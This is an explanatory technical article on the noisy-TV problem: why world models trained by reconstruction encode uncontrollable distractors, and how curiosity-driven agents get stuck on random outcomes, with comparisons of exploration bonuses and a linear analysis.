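# Why world models trained by reconstruction encode uncontrollable noise: the noisy-TV problem and its variants

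## World models, latent codes and the kinds of noise they meet

A world model is a learned model of an agent's environment. It compresses each observation, typically a camera image, into a short vector of numbers (the latent) and predicts how that vector will change, usually given the agent's next action. With such a model, a robot can compare possible actions by predicting their results, without carrying them all out. A common way to train the latent is to require that a second network can rebuild the image from it. This works well in clean simulators but much less well when part of the image moves for reasons unrelated to the agent, because the latent then fills up with information about that movement. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, a name borrowed from a rather different problem about curiosity.

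### The parts of a world model

Suppose a robot arm sits on a desk, with a camera pointing at it and a television playing in the background. The arm has to push a block onto one of two marks, and a small lamp on the desk shows which one. At each time step t, the camera records an image oₜ and the arm carries out a motor command aₜ.

The encoder e is the network that turns the image into the latent, zₜ = e(oₜ). In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) compress colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers each, into a latent of 192 numbers. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent with the state of the world. The state belongs to the environment and includes where the arm and the block are and what the television is showing, while the latent is what the encoder computes from the images. A single image leaves out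 parts of the state, such as how fast the arm is moving, so some encoders also take in earlier images and actions.

The dynamics predictor f takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent, ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ). Feeding each prediction back into f with the next action extends the forecast by another step, which is enough for planning. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) encodes a photograph of the goal, runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor, and picks the one whose final latent is nearest to the goal's latent. The robot executes the first few actions and then plans again.

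The decoder d maps the latent back to an image. Some world models need a decoder for training, while for others it is optional, and researchers train it afterwards on a frozen encoder to see what the latent contains.

### Two ways to train the latent

Reconstruction trains encoder and decoder together, to minimise the squared difference between the image and its rebuilt copy:

L_rec = ‖oₜ − d(e(oₜ))‖²

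Many models apply the same loss to the next image, which they decode from the predicted latent. Latent prediction drops the decoder. It compares the predicted latent with the latent that the encoder produces from the next image:

L_pred = ‖f(e(oₜ), aₜ) − e(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The main family of this kind is JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture.

The model encodes the television because the reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, whether or not the robot has any use for what those pixels show. Suppose the latent can hold only one number, and the television's brightness changes 2,000 pixels together while the arm's position changes 200 pixels by about as much. Storing the brightness then removes about ten times as much error as storing the arm's position.

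The latent-prediction loss is attractive because it does not involve pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the usual argument that pixel prediction forces a model to use capacity on texture, lighting and other detail that may have no bearing on action. But the latent-prediction loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector c and the predictor always outputs c. The loss is then zero, even though the latent contains no information about the scene.

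Reconstruction prevents the latent from collapsing to a constant. With a constant latent, the decoder can output only one image. The best choice is the average of all the training images, which leaves an error equal to the entire variance of the pixels. The loss falls whenever the latent accounts for more of that variance, whatever its source, so the same property that prevents collapse also leads the model to encode the noisy television.

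Latent prediction needs something extra to stop the encoder from collapsing to a constant latent. Maes and colleagues add a term that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, whereas a constant latent has no spread. An older method, VICReg, penalises any coordinate of the latent whose spread over a batch of images falls below a set level. Other researchers freeze an encoder already trained on different data, or compute the target latent with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, think the slow copy looks like a hack, because it prevents collapse through the training procedure while a constant latent still minimises the objective.

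All of these rule out the constant latent but do little else. A latent that tracks the television can still have a perfectly Gaussian distribution. *MotionJEPA* (2026) points out that a model can avoid complete collapse and still lose factors that the task requires. Byrd and colleagues found that latent-prediction models failed in practice once the image contained distractors, which are parts of the observation that vary but don't matter for the task. This isn't very surprising, since neither of the two losses contains anything about the task.

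### Two problems called the noisy TV

The older problem concerns agents that receive a reward for surprise, either on top of a reward for the task or in place of one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this reward as

rₜ = −log p(φ(oₜ₊₁) | oₜ, aₜ)

where φ is an encoder and p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what actually happened. Unlikely outcomes pay well. The idea is that surprise wears off as the model improves, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't seen. A television full of static breaks this, because no amount of training makes the next frame predictable and the reward never dries up. The agent stays and watches, a weakness that Burda and colleagues tested by putting a television in a simulated maze. The difficulty is much older than that experiment: *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using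 Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

The newer problem arises without curiosity or reward. A world model trains on a fixed set of recordings, and its latent uses its capacity to encode the television. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) uses the name in this sense and explains the curiosity version in a footnote.

These problems involve different kinds of noise. The curious agent gets stuck only if the television stays unpredictable, and a short film replayed often enough stops being surprising. A latent can fill up with even a perfectly predictable television, and the distractor in Huang's test system is quite predictable from one step to the next. The latent problem is the main subject from here on. The two problems are connected because an agent can compute surprise on latents, and if those latents left out the television, it would no longer surprise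 the agent.

Storing the television in the latent isn't harmful in itself. Zhu calls a latent control-sufficient if an agent acting on it can do as well as an agent with the full history of images and actions, and a latent that keeps everything meets that definition. The harm comes when the latent lacks the capacity for both the television and the arm, and information about the television displaces information about the arm. Potapov and colleagues attribute much of reconstruction's poor performance in their test system to this lack of capacity. Planning can suffer even when there is room for both. If the planner measures distance to the latent of a goal photograph, and that latent includes the television, then the goal includes whatever was on screen when somebody took the photograph, which no motor command can reproduce.

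### Controllable and relevant features

To call the television noise is to make two judgements about it: that the agent can't influence it, and that it doesn't matter. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, turns these into definitions. A feature is controllable if its next value depends on the action, and exogenous (uncontrollable) if it evolves independently of the action. It is relevant if it affects the reward or the best action. The arm on its desk supplies something for each of the four combinations:

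| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The arm and the block | A loose cable that the arm drags about |
| Uncontrollable | The lamp that shows which mark to use | The television, flicker in the room lights |

Where each part of the scene falls in the grid depends on the task. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar grid for a simulated arm in front of a television, but here the arm has to press a button that tints the screen green, and part of its reward is how green the screen looks. The blocks on the desk are now controllable and irrelevant, and the shaking camera and flickering lights are uncontrollable and irrelevant. The film on the television has become relevant, because a forest scene earns more reward than a snowy one.

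That is a weak sort of relevance, however. The reward is r₁(a) + r₂, where r₂ comes from the film and is the same whatever the arm does. It therefore cancels when the agent compares two actions, and the best plan is to press the button regardless of the film. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent can safely ignore exogenous features that only add to the reward like this. But an agent that ignores the lamp will choose the wrong mark about half the time, if the two marks come up equally often. Traffic lights are like the lamp, because drivers can't control them but shouldn't ignore them. Wind is a further complication for sailors, because it also moves the boat, even though the boat doesn't affect it.

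All of this sorts causes, and causes don't map neatly onto regions of the image. Byrd and colleagues write the world's dynamics as a product of two independent parts,

T(s′ | s, a) = T_c(sᶜ′ | sᶜ, a) · T_u(sᵘ′ | sᵘ)

where sᶜ is the controllable part of the state, sᵘ is the uncontrollable part, and a rendering function mixes both into one image. A shaking camera belongs entirely to sᵘ and yet displaces every pixel of the arm. Byrd and colleagues also concede that the split is no help if something exogenous blocks the view of the task. If a person walks between the camera and the block, the block simply isn't in the image.

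### How the noise behaves over time

Two equally bright, equally useless televisions can affect a world model differently depending on their persistence, or how well the present picture predicts the next one. The experiments include four variants.

- Noise that is new at every step. The television shows static, and the present frame carries no information about the next.
- Persistent noise, which drifts. Huang's distractor follows dₜ₊₁ = 0.9dₜ + vₜ, where vₜ is fresh randomness. In the long run the present value accounts for 81% of the variance of the next one, and the correlation is still about 0.48 after seven steps.
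- Noise that stays fixed within an episode. Somebody has paused the television, on a different picture for each recording. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes 17-frame videos with backgrounds of this kind, and a second set in which the background changes at every frame.
- Noise that the agent's action triggers, as if the arm were holding the remote control. This one fits the grid badly. The agent controls when the picture changes and has no say in what appears.

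Pendharkar's experiments cover much of this range by varying p, the probability that a two-valued feature repeats its previous value. At p = 0.5 the feature is a new coin toss at every step, and at p = 1 it never changes. Changing p does not affect the feature's relevance, so any resulting change in what the latent keeps must come from predictability.

Persistence makes no difference to a model that only reconstructs the current image. Shuffling the frames of a recording leaves L_rec unchanged, because each frame contributes its own error regardless of order. Only the amount of pixel variation matters. In latent prediction, the size of that variation matters less, because the encoder can scale any feature up or down, but persistence matters a great deal. There is little to gain from encoding static, since the predictor can't use it, whereas a paused picture is among the easiest things to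 predict. A method that handles static well may therefore fail on a paused picture, so "robust to noise" means little unless the kind of noise is specified.

### Linear probes and R-squared

Nobody can tell by looking at 192 numbers whether the arm's position is in there. Most of the experiments use a linear probe to find out. The researchers train the world model, freeze the encoder, and collect latents for images where they know the true value of some quantity s, which is easy in a simulator. They then fit a linear map ŝₜ = Wzₜ by least squares on one part of the data and score it on another part. The usual score is R-squared:

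R² = 1 − Σ(sₜ − ŝₜ)² / Σ(sₜ − s̄)²

Here s̄ is the average of s. A score of 1 means that the probe recovers the quantity exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time. The score can fall below zero on new data. Huang reports −0.010 for the distractor in one latent-prediction model, which is effectively zero. The ideal latent has a high R² for the arm and a low one for the television, so it is useful to probe for both. For features with two values, such as the lamp, accuracy is used instead of R². Pendharkar counts such a feature as retained if the probe's accuracy is at least 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

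A linear probe may score low even when the latent contains the information, because the information can be encoded in a form that a linear map can't read. Maes and colleagues probed several models for the angle of a block that an agent pushes around. For PLDM, an earlier latent-prediction model, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.745 with the true angle. A small neural network reading the same latents reached 0.972, so the latents contained information about the angle that the linear probe missed.

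Pendharkar uses the effective rank to check whether an encoder has lost one feature or nearly all of them. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the latents vary (formally, the exponential of the entropy of their normalised singular values), and a constant encoder has an effective rank of 1. If the probe can't find the lamp and the effective rank is near 1, the latent has collapsed and lost the other features too. If the rank is high, the latent still encodes other things and has dropped the lamp in particular. A high probe score means that the arm's position is available in the latent, but a planner that measures distances across all 192 numbers may still not make good use of it.

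## A curious agent in front of a television

An agent that earns a point only for reaching the far end of a maze will rarely get there by wandering at random, and until it does it has nothing to learn from. Curiosity is a way around this. The agent predicts the encoding of its next observation and receives the size of its mistake as an extra reward:

bₜ = ‖f(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁)‖²

This bonus equals the surprise reward −log p, up to constants, when p is a Gaussian of fixed spread, and it is the version Burda and colleagues used. It sends the agent to places where its predictions are still poor. But predictions can be poor because the agent has seen too little or because the outcome is random, and more experience doesn't make a random outcome predictable.

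### Why random events keep paying

Suppose the robot arm on the desk can press two buttons. One always rings a bell, which the model records as 1. The other switches the television to a random channel, where the picture is bright (1) or dark (0) with equal probability. The model starts by predicting 0.5 for both buttons, and each ring moves its prediction for the bell halfway to 1. The reward is the squared prediction error, so ringing the bell earns 0.25 the first time, then 0.0625, then about 0.016, and the total never exceeds one third. For the channel button, no prediction does better on average than 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. Each press therefore earns 0.25, and a hundred presses earn 25.

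In general, if an outcome y has mean μ and the model predicts m, the expected squared error is

E[(y − m)²] = (μ − m)² + Var(y)

Learning reduces only the term (μ − m)². The variance remains, at zero for the bell and 0.25 for the television. The agent can keep collecting the television's variance as reward forever, so it maximizes its reward by changing channels all day.

A curious agent can also get stuck on an outcome that isn't random but is very hard to predict. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. Predicting where each key ends up is so hard that the error stays high, and the robot may never move on to another object.

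### From Schmidhuber to the maze

Jürgen Schmidhuber published two papers on curiosity in 1991. Burda and colleagues cite one for rewarding prediction error and the other for rewarding improvement in prediction. Rewarding improvement already addresses the problem of noise, because an agent cannot get better at predicting a coin toss. The example of a television showing white noise seems to have come later. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, take it from Schmidhuber's 2010 paper. They also note that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure improvement, and they used prediction error instead.

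Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in dozens of simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and many of the agents still scored well. The television problem didn't show up in the games, so they built a 3D maze of nine rooms to study it. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

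Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The reward at the goal may have helped, since an agent driven only by curiosity has no such reason to leave the screen.

### Where the agent measures its error

The encoder φ determines what can count as a surprise. Once the model has learned everything learnable, the remaining bonus is the variance of φ(oₜ₊₁) given the present code and the action. If φ discards the television, that variance contains nothing from the screen. If φ keeps it, the noise becomes permanent reward. Burda and colleagues compared four choices:

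| Error measured on | What happens to static on the screen | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | All of it counts | Hard to predict, with errors dominated by small details |
| Autoencoder features | They may keep it | They change during training |
| Random features (an untrained, frozen network) | An arbitrary part gets through | They may lose something important |
| Inverse-dynamics features (trained to reveal which action the agent took) | They drop it, unless the agent causes it | They may lose what the agent can't affect |

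Pixels did badly in every environment. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features, and training with them was somewhat unstable. Random features did surprisingly well, although inverse-dynamics features beat them in 55% of the Atari games. The television problem didn't appear in these games, so the comparison is weak evidence of how noise affects each feature space.

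In 2017, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of an agent's view in a 3D maze with white noise unrelated to its actions. The agent still got a perfect score when its curiosity reward was based on errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features, but it struggled when the reward was based on errors in predicting pixels, although the pixel-based agent had solved the same maze without the noise.

A world model trained by reconstruction has the same problem as the autoencoder. Its latent tends to encode whatever accounts for a lot of pixel variance, so a curiosity bonus computed on that latent may well reward the agent for watching the television.

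### A television with a remote control

Inverse-dynamics features come from a guessing task. The encoder processes oₜ and oₜ₊₁ separately, and another network has to work out from the two codes which action the agent took. White noise that appears regardless of the action is useless for this, so the encoder has no reason to keep it. (The same task can train the latent of a world model.)

If the agent now has a remote control, a changed picture means it must have pressed the button, so the picture becomes useful for guessing the action. The encoder processes one image at a time and can't record the change itself, so it has to keep something about each picture for the other network to compare. Keeping only whether the picture is bright or dark would reveal half of the channel changes. But the model couldn't predict brightness in the two-button example, so with brightness in the features the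 agent again earns 0.25 per press.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how severe this problem is in MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced its true position and speed with random numbers. They then divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent visited 91% of the bins without the extra action and 13% with it, the largest drop of the seven methods tested.

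### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposes a bonus that avoids random outcomes by not forecasting. A predictor ĝ learns to reproduce the output of an untrained network g with fixed random weights, and the bonus is its error on the current observation, ‖ĝ(o) − g(o)‖². Each observation has one correct answer, so the error can only come from the predictor, usually because it has had little training on similar observations. If the television has just one bright picture and one dark picture, the bonus for both soon fades.

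Real static is harder because a screen of 1,000 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different pictures, so the agent practically never sees the same one twice. The bonus then fades only if the predictor generalises from old static to new static.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, tested this in a small grid maze where the agent sees only the squares around it. Random network distillation explored the whole maze when the randomness came from four drifting blocks. It did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and much worse when the pixels appeared each time the agent chose to do nothing. In that last case, the agent can fill every frame with static by continuing to do nothing, and so never get a clear view of the maze.

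The bonus can also fade too much. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback, because the predictor eventually adapts to everything and leaves no signal to guide exploration. In the maze without noise, Jarrett and colleagues' agents stopped exploring after they had reached every part of it. The method became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But the game is largely deterministic, so this is weak evidence of how the method handles a noisy television.

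*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a more recent test in a four-room maze, where one room had an extra coordinate that took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step. An agent with random network distillation spent about two to four times as long in that room as a goal-conditioned agent, which learns to reach a specified goal. The extra time reduced its success rate surprisingly little, with a drop of about 11% compared with 8% for the goal-conditioned agent.

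### Disagreement within an ensemble

In their 2019 paper, Pathak and colleagues kept the forecasting but changed the reward. They train five models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of the predictions:

bₜ = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(oₜ, aₜ) − f̄(oₜ, aₜ)‖²

Here K is the number of models and f̄ is their average prediction. In unfamiliar places the models' predictions differ. For the channel button they all approach 0.5, and the bonus disappears once they match, even though each prediction is still wrong every time. If each model averaged n independent presses, the variance between models would be about 0.25/n. After 100 presses that is 0.0025, while the prediction error is still 0.25.

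Pathak and colleagues checked this in a toy environment made of handwritten digits, where a 0 always leads to another 0 and a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. They also tested agents in the maze. Rewarding disagreement worked about as well as rewarding prediction error without the television, and better when the maze had the television and its remote control.

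One objection to an ensemble is its size. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for the ensemble, compared with 2.65 million for a single dynamics model. Jarrett and colleagues add that the models often converge on the same outputs too early, and the agent then stops exploring things it hasn't learned. The models also take time to stop disagreeing about noise, and the agent may spend much of that time in front of the television. In the MountainCar test, coverage with an ensemble fell from 91% to 61%.

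### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's other idea from 1991 was to reward the agent for improvement in its model's predictions. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) discusses this as the learning progress hypothesis. The channel button earns no reward, because its prediction error is 0.25 before and after each round of training, while the bell earns a reward for as long as the model is getting better at predicting it. It is difficult to measure improvement without using a lot of computation.

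Hou and colleagues compute the bonus with two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other estimates the logarithm of the error that the predictor would have made before its latest round of training. The bonus is this estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. They estimate the expected error because comparing against a single earlier model can give a negative bonus even when the model has learned something.

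In the MountainCar test, adding noise reduced coverage with the learning-progress bonus only from 77% to 67%, the smallest drop of any method. Coverage with random network distillation fell from 46% to 28%. With noise, learning progress also covered more than the ensemble, which reached 61%, but this lead is less certain because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied a lot. Without noise, learning progress covered considerably less than the ensemble. It could also fail when a skill takes a long time to show any improvement, because the agent gets no bonus while it practises and may give up on something it could have learned.

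### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a bet on a hidden die. A player who bets on six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which fully explains the loss. So the agent should be curious only about outcomes it still can't explain in hindsight.

After each step, a network computes a vector z from what happened, and z should contain whatever was unpredictable. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the earlier observation, the action and z. For the channel button, z only has to encode "bright" or "dark" for the reconstruction to be perfect and the bonus to be zero.

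If z could simply copy the whole outcome, the agent would have no curiosity about anything, including the bell. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which also counts towards the bonus, for any dependence between z and the earlier observation and action. This lets z store the brightness of a random channel without a penalty, but not whether the bell rang, because that depends on which button the arm pressed.

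In the grid maze, an agent using BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts latents, immediately got stuck triggering the on-demand static and selected the do-nothing action endlessly. With hindsight added, the agent explored as well as it did in the maze without noise. The weak point is the penalty, which another network estimates from a limited batch of examples. If the estimate is too low, predictable information can leak into z, and the agent loses interest in things it could still learn. The evidence outside the maze is also weaker, because the comparison on ten difficult Atari games used a single run per game.

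### Curiosity inside a world model

An agent with a world model can look for surprises in imagined futures before it acts. Plan2Explore, the method of *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), trains an ensemble to predict the next latent and rewards the agent for reaching imagined latents on which the ensemble disagrees. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, noticed that an imagined sequence of 15 steps can collect the full bonus 15 times for the same uncertain corner of a maze. Their reward is

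rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − cₜ)

where Kₜₜ is the disagreement at step t, σ²d is an estimate of the noise summed over the d dimensions of the latent, and cₜ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the sequence already account for.

They compared this with six other bonuses, all on top of DreamerV2, a world model that learns by reconstruction. In three grid-world tasks, a "drop" action that was useless for the task randomly changed the colours of the floor or an orb. Random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity fell to almost no successes on all three tasks, while Plan2Explore and CIG kept succeeding, with CIG ahead. A method that multiplies ensemble disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode also fell to almost no successes, so having an ensemble wasn't sufficient.

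The results for simulated robots are less consistent. When a four-legged robot could recolour the walls of its maze, CIG kept nearly all of its coverage and Plan2Explore lost some. Random network distillation stalled near the start, but it also stalled there with plain walls, so the noise doesn't explain the failure. In a puzzle with nine buttons, where pressing the centre one recoloured the robot, random network distillation kept most of its coverage, and the method that multiplies two bonuses did better with the noise than without it. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for that improvement. The centre button is also part of the puzzle, so an agent that presses it for the colours also changes the puzzle.

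Joseph and colleagues call ensemble methods immune by construction to this kind of noise, which is roughly right for colours drawn afresh each time but not for a film. Much of a film is learnable, so the models' predictions for each new clip disagree until the models have learned it, and a learning-progress bonus would reward watching it too. Neither bonus depends on whether what the agent learns is useful. Even where the disagreement bonus stops the agent from seeking out noise, it doesn't remove the noise from the latent, because in DreamerV2 the reconstruction loss still trains the encoder.

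Huang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Separated World Model for Exploration in Visually Distracted Environments*, put driving videos behind simulated robots. The agents first explored without any task reward and then trained briefly on a task. When the task was to make a walking robot stand up, Plan2Explore reached 0.54 of an expert's score after 100,000 frames of exploration, while their own method, SeeX, reached 0.95. SeeX computes disagreement only on a part of the latent meant to exclude the video. After a million frames both scored 1.00, so here too the video only delayed Plan2Explore. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to Plan2Explore's use of the whole latent, but SeeX also trains the robot's controller on the cleaner part, so better exploration may account for only some of it.

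## A linear system with a loud distractor

With a linear encoder and decoder, we can work out in advance which latent minimises the reconstruction loss, and the answer depends only on variance. Nobody can do this for deep networks and camera images.

### Why reconstruction keeps the directions of greatest variance

The observation x is a list of m numbers, such as pixel values, each with its average subtracted. A linear encoder multiplies x by a matrix W₁ to get k latents, z = W₁x, and a linear decoder returns x̂ = W₂z. Training minimises E‖x − W₂W₁x‖².

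With k latents, the decoder can only output points on a k-dimensional plane inside the m-dimensional space. Take any such plane, spanned by perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₖ. The point on it nearest to x is the perpendicular projection of x, and by Pythagoras the squared error is ‖x‖² minus the squared length of that projection. Averaging over the data gives

error = total variance − [Var(u₁·x) + … + Var(uₖ·x)]

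Training can't change the total variance of the data, so it can reduce the error only by tilting the plane toward directions with more variance.

The covariance matrix E[xxᵀ] determines the best plane. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of x along vᵢ, ordered from largest to smallest. A plane captures a variance of c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + …, where cᵢ is the squared length of vᵢ's projection onto the plane. Each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to the plane's dimension k, so the captured variance is largest when cᵢ = 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest. The error is then the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

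This is principal component analysis (PCA), and the vᵢ are the principal components. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, trace the result to a 1936 theorem by Eckart and Young. They also point out that the loss determines the plane but not the latents. Multiplying z by any invertible matrix leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder multiplies by the inverse. A linear probe can also undo such a matrix, so R² depends only on the plane.

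Many world models use a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead. Its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over latents, and its loss includes a penalty on the information they carry. The penalty doesn't change the ranking in the linear case. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) proves that the best linear VAE also recovers the principal components. The decoder weight for a component of variance λ is √(λ − σ²), where σ² is the variance that the model attributes to random noise in each pixel. A component with less variance than σ² gets no weight, even if there are unused latents.

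### One latent and two features

Suppose the robot's observation consists of two independent numbers, the arm's position s and the television's brightness d. The arm has variance 1 and persistence 0.99, while the television has variance 4 and persistence 0.9:

sₜ₊₁ = 0.99sₜ + wₜ

dₜ₊₁ = 0.9dₜ + vₜ

Each time step adds fresh noise, with variance 0.0199 for the arm and 0.76 for the television, which keeps the variance of each signal constant. The model has a single latent, z = as + bd, where a and b are learned in training.

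The total variance is 5. Storing the television leaves a reconstruction error of 1, compared with 4 for storing the arm, so a latent trained by reconstruction stores the television.

Predicting the next observation instead of reconstructing the current one barely helps here, even though the arm is more predictable than the television. The best forecast of a feature's next value is its present value times its persistence ρ. If the feature has variance V, this forecast reduces the error by ρ²V, which is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 for the television and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for the arm. A latent that mixes the two reduces the error by a weighted average of these amounts, so encoding the television alone is still best. Encoding the arm would be better only if the television's variance were below 1.21, compared with 1 for reconstruction.

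With latent prediction and the variance of z fixed at 1, the latent stores the arm instead of the television. The encoder would have to halve the television's signal to store it, which removes its advantage in variance. The best prediction of the next latent is r times the present one, where r is the correlation between them, and the loss is 1 − r². That's 0.19 for the television and 0.0199 for the arm. If a share q of the latent's variance comes from the arm, then r = 0.99q + 0.9(1 − q), so the loss falls as q rises and is lowest at q = 1. The result would be the same if the television's variance were 400.

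Without the fixed variance, the encoder could reduce this loss simply by shrinking the latent until it collapsed.

Larger numbers in the table are better. The last column gives results with static in place of the drifting picture. The static has the same variance but is new at every step.

| Objective | Ranks features by | Arm | Drifting television | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the current observation | V | 1 | 4 | 4 |
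| Predict the next observation | ρ²V | 0.98 | 3.24 | 0 |
| Predict the next latent, variance fixed at 1 | ρ² | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0 |

Latent prediction encodes the arm only because the arm changes more slowly than the television. If the television's persistence were 0.995, its loss would be about 0.01, half the arm's, and the latent would encode the television instead. The extreme case is a background that never changes within an episode.

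### Noise redrawn at every step

Static has a persistence of zero, so storing it doesn't reduce the error in predicting the next observation. A latent that stored it would have a latent-prediction loss of 1, the worst possible. Training with either predictive objective therefore leaves static out of the latent, while training with reconstruction still encodes it in preference to the arm.

This assumes that the static has its own direction in the observation. If it shares a direction with the arm's position, the encoder can't separate the two from one frame. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) work out this case for consecutive video frames in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*. A feature's effective persistence is its own persistence times the share of its observed variance that isn't fresh noise. With fresh noise of variance 0.25 on the arm, the arm's effective persistence drops from 0.99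 to 0.99/1.25 ≈ 0.79. That is below the television's 0.9, so latent prediction would now store the television. In a real image, many pixels show the arm, so the encoder can average out some of the noise.

The result also assumes unlimited data. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) describes tests on simulated robots with extra, freshly random numbers appended to the state. As more were added, performance fell much faster with observation prediction than with latent prediction, even though neither should encode the noise when data is unlimited. A likely reason is that a model with limited data can find chance patterns in the noise, and a model that predicts observations has a separate target for every noisy number. With 128 distractors, every method, including latent prediction, did much worse on a four-legged robot.

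### Whether training finds the best latent

This analysis describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. Many latent-prediction methods don't fix the variance explicitly and rely on details of the training procedure to avoid collapse.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, study a linear encoder in a world with finitely many states. They fit the predictor much faster than the encoder and don't send gradients through the target latent. They prove that, under these conditions, latents that start out different can't merge. If the matrix of transition probabilities is symmetric, training also moves the latents towards its eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue here is the persistence of its feature, so the ranking is the same as in the worked example. Because the ranking uses absolute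 values, a feature that flips sign at every step counts as highly predictable.

However, training is not guaranteed to get there. In a two-state example, training that started near the wrong eigenvector ended at a mixture of the two eigenvectors. For asymmetric matrices, the quantity that training is supposed to increase can even fall.

A more recent analysis explains when a direction dies out early in training. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, look at an encoder whose weights are all close to zero. Their equations become simple if the predictor multiplies every latent by a fixed number α and the target encoder is an exact copy of the current one. The weight on a feature then grows at the rate

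αV(ρ − α)

so the feature survives if its persistence exceeds α. With α = 0.95, the arm's weight grows and the television's shrinks. With α = 1, both disappear, which is collapse. With α = 0.8, both grow, at rates of about 0.15 for the arm and 0.32 for the television. Variance has no influence on which features survive, but a loud feature that does survive grows faster. De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary between learning and collapse in more than 800 configurations, although these predicted hidden parts of data tables and not the next frame of a video.

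Loudness also affects the order in which the deep linear networks studied by Littwin and colleagues learn features. When the network predicts observations, it learns features in order of the covariance ρV between one frame and the next. When it predicts latents, the order also depends on ρ itself, and more strongly with more layers. In one experiment with a five-layer encoder, the features with the highest covariance had the lowest ρ, and latent prediction learned the features in exactly the opposite order from observation prediction.

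That reversal wouldn't happen in the worked example. The covariances are 0.99 for the arm and 3.6 for the television, and the difference in persistence is too small to offset this, so both objectives would learn the television first. Littwin and colleagues' encoder has as many latents as inputs, so it eventually learns both. A five-layer encoder then gives each feature a weight of ρ⁵, which is 0.95 for the arm and 0.59 for the television. Latent prediction without a fixed variance therefore gives the television less weight than the arm but doesn't remove it.

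### Huang's noisy-TV system

Huang built a larger version of this problem to compare the objectives. The observation has 20 numbers, made from a 4-dimensional signal s and a 4-dimensional distractor d:

xₜ = Csₜ + σDdₜ + εₜ

C and D are fixed random matrices with columns of length 1, σ is the distractor's scale, and εₜ is a small amount of sensor noise. The distractor has a persistence of 0.9. The signal rotates at each step and receives fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The system has no actions or rewards, so nothing in it is controllable, and the signal is the signal only because Huang labelled it that way.

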